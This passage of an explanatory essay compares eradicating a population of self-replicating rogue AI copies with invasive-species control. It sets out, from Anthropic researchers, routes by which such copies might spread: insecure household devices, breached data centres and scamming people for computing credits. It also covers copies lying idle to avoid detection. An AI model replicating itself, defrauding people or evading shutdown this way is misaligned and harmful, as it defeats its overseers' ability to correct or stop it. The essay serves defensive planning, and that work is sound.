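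But owners don't always install fixes. Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Cheap household devices are often poorly secured, and no single company controls them. Dependence on a few providers also helps an attacker who breaks into one of them.

Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Cybernews, describe three forms that replication might take, and these considerations affect each differently. A population on insecure household devices would probably grow slowly but be very hard to clear. One that breached data centres might grow fast, but relatively few companies would have to act to stop it. One that scammed people for computing credits would depend on providers that could close its accounts once they recognised them. The most dangerous case would be a slow population on household devices that later gained access to data centres, because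 it could return from the devices after the data centres were cleared.

Some experts doubt that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggests. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in its post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Others blame lax security at OpenAI, not rogue AI, for this summer's incidents. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. These objections mainly concern how likely a spreading AI population is. If one did appear, its doubling time and escape rate would still determine how hard it was to remove.

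### Lessons that carry over

The numerical limits from pest control should not be applied to AI. The limit of 1,000 hectares for weeds reflects how fast people can walk and how long seeds live, and the ratio of 1.3 for insects reflects the tools and choices of the agencies that fought them. Some lessons do apply to software, because they depend only on survivors multiplying.

Removal still has to outpace growth. If copies double every day, weekly sweeps of the network must each remove more than 99.2 percent of them to stop the population growing. The threshold falls to about 80 percent if copies double every three days, and to about 15 percent if they double every 30 days. For a fast-growing population, sweeping more often may therefore be more practical than sweeping more thoroughly.

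Agencies would also need to have their authority to act in place before anyone found a copy. California took 17 days to start treating *Caulerpa taxifolia*, and the alga spread little in that time. An AI population that doubled daily would grow 131,000-fold in 17 days if nothing limited it. Cloud companies, device makers and governments could agree in advance who may order a shutdown and who pays for the disruption, as Australia's governments and farm industries agreed on how to share eradication costs. Many of the copies would probably be abroad, where an agreement within one country would not help.

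A long period without a find would be weaker evidence of eradication for AI copies than for animals. Rats that survive baiting breed until somebody notices them, but a copy could stay idle. Searchers would need to measure how many copies they miss. The divers in California tested their own searches by planting plastic seaweed, and searchers could do the same by putting harmless test programs on machines whose owners agreed. This test would overstate the share of copies they find if real copies were harder to find than the test programs.

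Finally, planners need a fallback in case eradication fails. Containment would be difficult because a network has no natural perimeter. The researchers at Anthropic recommend making systems harder to invade while preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". That would mean long-term control, like Florida's permanent campaign against water hyacinth. Better security would be worth paying for because it slows growth during an eradication attempt and limits the damage if the attempt fails.
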